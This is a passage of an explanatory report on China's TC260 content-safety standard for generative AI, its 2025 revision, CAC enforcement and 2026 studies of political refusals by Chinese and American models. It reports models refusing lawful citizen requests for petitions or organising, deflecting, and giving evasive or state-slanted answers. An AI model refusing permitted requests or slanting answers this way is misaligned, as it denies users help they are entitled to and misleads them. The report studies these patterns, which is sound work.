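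Moving the pass marks is a larger change on paper. The thresholds for training data and refusals now appear only in the reference appendix, and the main text keeps just the general rule on which questions to refuse. The sizes of the question banks were already recommendations, so moving them to an appendix changes little. The standard also now recommends writing annotation rules for all 31 risks instead of requiring it.

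Companies gain the most freedom in choosing data. Without the ban on blocked information, they may be able to use a chemistry article from a blocked website if the source stays within the 5% limit on illegal and unhealthy information. Other laws may still restrict how they obtain the article.

Dropping the "positive" content clause removes a duty to steer conversations, but a model still isn't free to criticise the political system, because A.1 covers that separately. Under the new rule on suspensions, a company may tolerate more violations than before or suspend a user sooner, as long as it announces its rule.

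The new standard also lacks the 2024 clause that told companies to submit an assessment report when they file. Its introduction describes the document as support for filing, registration and testing. It is a recommended standard. China has a mandatory standard for generative AI, GB 45438-2025, but it covers the labels on AI-generated content.

#### What became stricter

The question banks should now include every language and medium that a service offers, such as text, images, audio and video. Previously, a company could have tested a bilingual chatbot only in Chinese. Reviewers should also check at least 4,000 items of training data for each medium, whereas the minimum in the 2024 document was 4,000 in total. A service trained on all four media would therefore need at least 16,000. These instructions are also in the reference appendix, so a company could try to justify a smaller test, but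 it would be taking a risk with the CAC.

The rules for models on phones and other devices are firmer because they are in the main text. A model that runs entirely on a phone can work without the company's servers and the filters on them. The standard requires a security module on the device that checks the model's output against keywords and keeps logs. The module must fetch new keyword lists when the device goes online and allow the logs to be uploaded or exported. These rules already affect products. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) counts seven on-device phone services among the filings of July and August 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China added three more in September and October.

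CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. This doubt seems most plausible for rules that require an inspector to look through training data. The CAC can check compliance with A.1 much more easily, by asking the model questions.

### Campaigns and new laws

The CAC also runs campaigns against services after launch. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, with poor management of training data among its targets, and in June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. The first phase of its 2026 campaign dealt with over 14,000, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. These totals are weak evidence of how often the CAC punishes a company for a political answer, because they combine different problems,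 including impersonation and vulgar content, and many of the providers may simply have skipped the filing procedure.

New laws can widen A.1 without any change to the standard, because item h) covers whatever other laws and administrative regulations prohibit. The Ethnic Unity Law of 2026 may widen it on ethnic questions, especially under item c), whose sample questions already cover efforts to preserve Uyghur culture. If regulators use the law to apply item c) to cultural preservation, output defending schooling in Uyghur or Tibetan could break the rules even if it expresses no hostility to anyone.

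## What Chinese models refuse, and the dispute over state censorship, 2025 to 2026

Two studies published in 2026 measured which political requests Chinese models refuse. Both found strong restrictions on Chinese politics, but the researchers in both warned that they had not shown what caused the restrictions.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked most models every question 100 times, each time in a new conversation.

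When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal only if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", so these figures leave out long evasive answers.

They also counted answers that missed the key facts completely. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A model trained on little text about Liu might produce this error without anyone intending it. Another answer left the Great Firewall out of an account of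 internet censorship and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, which is harder to explain as an accident.

Some refusals had no obvious connection to politics. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than regulation. If censored Chinese text were the whole cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Models refused more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects such as regulations and historical events. The smaller gap is good evidence against general explanations, such as weaker technology or different customers, but weaker evidence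 against an effect of censored training data. Pan and Xu confirmed that a subject was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about it, so Chinese models had probably seen more text on those subjects too.

ChatGLM had the fewest refusals of the Chinese models and was the only one in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with the Measures having made models more restrictive, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the result. They state that their study does not establish cause. It provides even less evidence about A.1, because three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before TC260-003 existed.

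### The same request in different countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, examined what triggers a refusal. They wrote 72 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen seeking help with lawful, non-violent political activity, on topics such as the minimum wage and online speech rules. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

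When prompted in English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, compared with 24.0% of the same requests set abroad and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a lawful petition in Canada, but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. General caution can't explain this difference, since the activity was the same.

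Half of the requests asked for help organising other people. The other half asked for help with research or writing that one person could do alone. The table gives the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over the three settings:

| Position of the user | Expressing a view alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

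Organising raised the refusal rate by about 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised it by 15. Even the government's supporters were refused more than twice as often when they wanted to organise. For non-political events, such as a charity book drive, organising added only 8 points.

This pattern resembles one that Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported in 2013 on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together to act. The models are less selective, since they also refused 41.7% of the requests that expressed opposition without organising anyone. They can usually distinguish these from requests about organising people. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95.2% of such criticism as non-mobilising. The fourth,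 Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests about organising people in China.

#### Deflection and slanted answers

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had almost the same effect as in English. The gap between requests set in China and requests set abroad was much smaller, but still present. One reason is that the models deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English, for example by sending the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified advice. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap, but it stays smaller than in English. The Chinese figures are preliminary, since two AI reviewers coded the answers and nobody had yet resolved their disagreements.

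Vision-language models may be moving in a similar direction. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, the share of answers that advanced the official narrative rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. The generations also differ in size and design, which could account for some of the change.

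In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) gave DeepSeek's chat model 5 out of 10 for its answers about Taiwan in Chinese and 1 out of 10 for those in English. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, passed only answers that acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, so a neutral answer could also fail.

#### Results that complicate the picture

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are stricter than American ones about politics specifically. They compared harmful political requests, in categories such as election manipulation, with equally severe requests on other subjects. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests, but not statistically significantly so (p = 0.243), and this difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. With only four models on each side, the test could have missed a real difference, but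 the result gives little support to the claim that Chinese models are stricter about politics everywhere.

American models also treated China differently, refusing 22.9% of the citizens' requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. They were also less likely to help people organise. Chinese and American models therefore differ mainly in degree, and a refusal about China is not in itself a sign of Chinese regulation.

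### Do companies restrict more than A.1 asks?

Nothing in A.1 plainly covers a lawful petition in support of the government's minimum-wage policy. Such a petition doesn't incite subversion, promote hatred or spread false information. The closest match is item c), on undermining social stability, but to apply it a company would have to assume that collecting signatures is destabilising whatever cause they support.

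Section 5.2 of the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) keeps the 2024 rule that, apart from obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to induce prohibited content, "all other questions shall be answered". Read literally, the standard does not allow a model to refuse to help with the petition.

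The companies have some excuse, because the requests also covered strikes, sit-ins and street protests. Chinese law requires police permission for demonstrations, and the police seldom grant it, so a developer may doubt that a protest in Beijing and Shanghai would be lawful even if the user insists it is. The Interim Measures also show official concern about services with a "capacity for social mobilization", although that phrase does not ban any content. Criticism by one person is easier to connect to the standard's text, because a strict reader could treat it as damage to the country's image under item b).

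Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may be refusing too much as a precaution, which fits the Hangzhou employee's account. But the researchers could not separate this explanation from the effects of training data or general safety training.

### State media and the question of cause

Training data can make a model favour a government without any instruction from a regulator. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, to material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents, and up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

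The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 on some of this material. After 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. They also asked a commercial model the same questions in Chinese and English, and nine annotators found the Chinese version more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of comparisons. The commercial models in the study were American, so China's AI rules can't explain the result. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) found that every model tested leaned towards the kind of text that survives Chinese censorship.

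State media in the training data explain a favourable tone better than refusals. A model can learn to call China a democracy from a newspaper article, but the article contains no examples of a chatbot declining to help with a petition. If Chinese text were the main cause of the refusals, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad should be widest in Chinese, but Liu and colleagues found it wider in English. American models are also trained on web text that includes Chinese state media, yet they refused requests set in China only about a quarter as often as Chinese models did. This comparison is rough because Chinese developers probably use more Chinese text.

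There is also some direct evidence of regulatory pressure. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report on its 2025 campaign, which credits 360 and another company with more accurate blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content". The report also notes that Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources. Regulation therefore probably accounts for a substantial part of the refusals, but it is unknown how much of that is due to A.1 in particular.

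### The case against A.1

Pan and Xu use "censorship" to mean government-mandated restriction. Much of A.1 is censorship in that sense, including the ban on terrorist propaganda, which few people would object to. It is harder to decide which of the restrictions are legitimate.

Critics who rely on human rights law object most to the political items. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, argues in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that international law gives political expression especially strong protection, and that laws penalising criticism of the government are incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The Covenant allows limits on speech for national security or public order if they are clear in law and necessary. A precise ban on incitement to terrorism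 could meet that test, but a ban on damaging the country's image, with no exception for true statements, would almost certainly fail it.

The qualified rate gives every violation equal weight, so under the shared heading an answer that recruits for a terrorist group counts the same as one that embarrasses the leadership. Unlike TC260, CSET separates out the rules on questions about China's political system and history, describing them as specific to a "tightly censored" internet. Some Chinese-language research follows TC260's approach. Yang and colleagues cite ChineseSafe, a test set of 205,000 items that treats political content as a category of safety.

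The undefined terms are a further problem. The three legal experts in the study by Cui and colleagues agreed only moderately on what complies with Chinese content rules, and a developer has to make the same judgements for millions of conversations. If companies refuse doubtful requests, vague wording restricts more speech than a precise ban would. The high refusal rates for lawful requests are consistent with this, though they don't prove it.

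### The Chinese case for the rules

Chinese officials present the rules as necessary for safety and order. The introduction to the 2025 standard describes new risks from generative AI that make it "urgently necessary to establish safety baselines". This argument is persuasive for items d) to f), and a government that fears unrest has reason to worry about a tool that can write thousands of rumours in an hour. It is much less persuasive as a reason to refuse a citizen who wants help writing an objection to a tax. Refusing such requests may even work against stability because, as Liu and colleagues note, without criticism rulers might miss grievances and failed policies.

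A second argument is that the internet within China's territory falls under Chinese sovereignty and that other countries should respect this, as the Chinese government declared in a 2010 white paper. This supports China's authority to make rules for domestic services, the only ones TC260-003 covers. But having the authority to make a rule does not show that the rule is justified, and A.1 restricts the speech of Chinese users most.

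Defenders also reply, correctly, that every country limits speech. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia on 2,371 political figures. It found refusals or omissions in models from all three, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. However, the paper uses "censorship" for any such gap, whether or not a government required it or a developer intended it. Its results show that Western models withhold political information too, but not that Western governments impose anything like items a) to c).

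The most specific defence is that the rules forbid excessive refusal. TC260-003 limits refusals to 5% on its must-answer questions, which critics often overlook. This limit may partly explain why models deflect in Chinese instead of openly refusing. But the must-answer bank covers subjects such as history and culture, and nothing requires it to include requests for help with a petition. A model could therefore pass while refusing nearly all the requests that Liu and colleagues set in China.

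### Effects outside China

Restrictions that developers train into a model remain when someone downloads it in another country. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's restrictions carried over to smaller models trained on its answers. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies may unknowingly pass on such restrictions, and mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. Ahmed and colleagues are more worried about Chinese speakers abroad, who may receive answers shaped by censorship meant for people in China.

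Models made outside China may also spread state censorship. In a test run from Australia, the Oversight Board asked ten models, most of them American, for flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. On average the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about freer countries. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, called this "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders" in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

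The averages hide large differences, described in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material. The Board could not determine the cause. A.1 is an unlikely cause for the American models because their developers don't offer them to the public in mainland China.

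China's position on sovereignty gives little support to applying the restrictions abroad. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on suppliers of AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and follow their laws. Australian law doesn't forbid a flyer criticising Xi, and the Interim Measures don't require a Chinese company to block one there.
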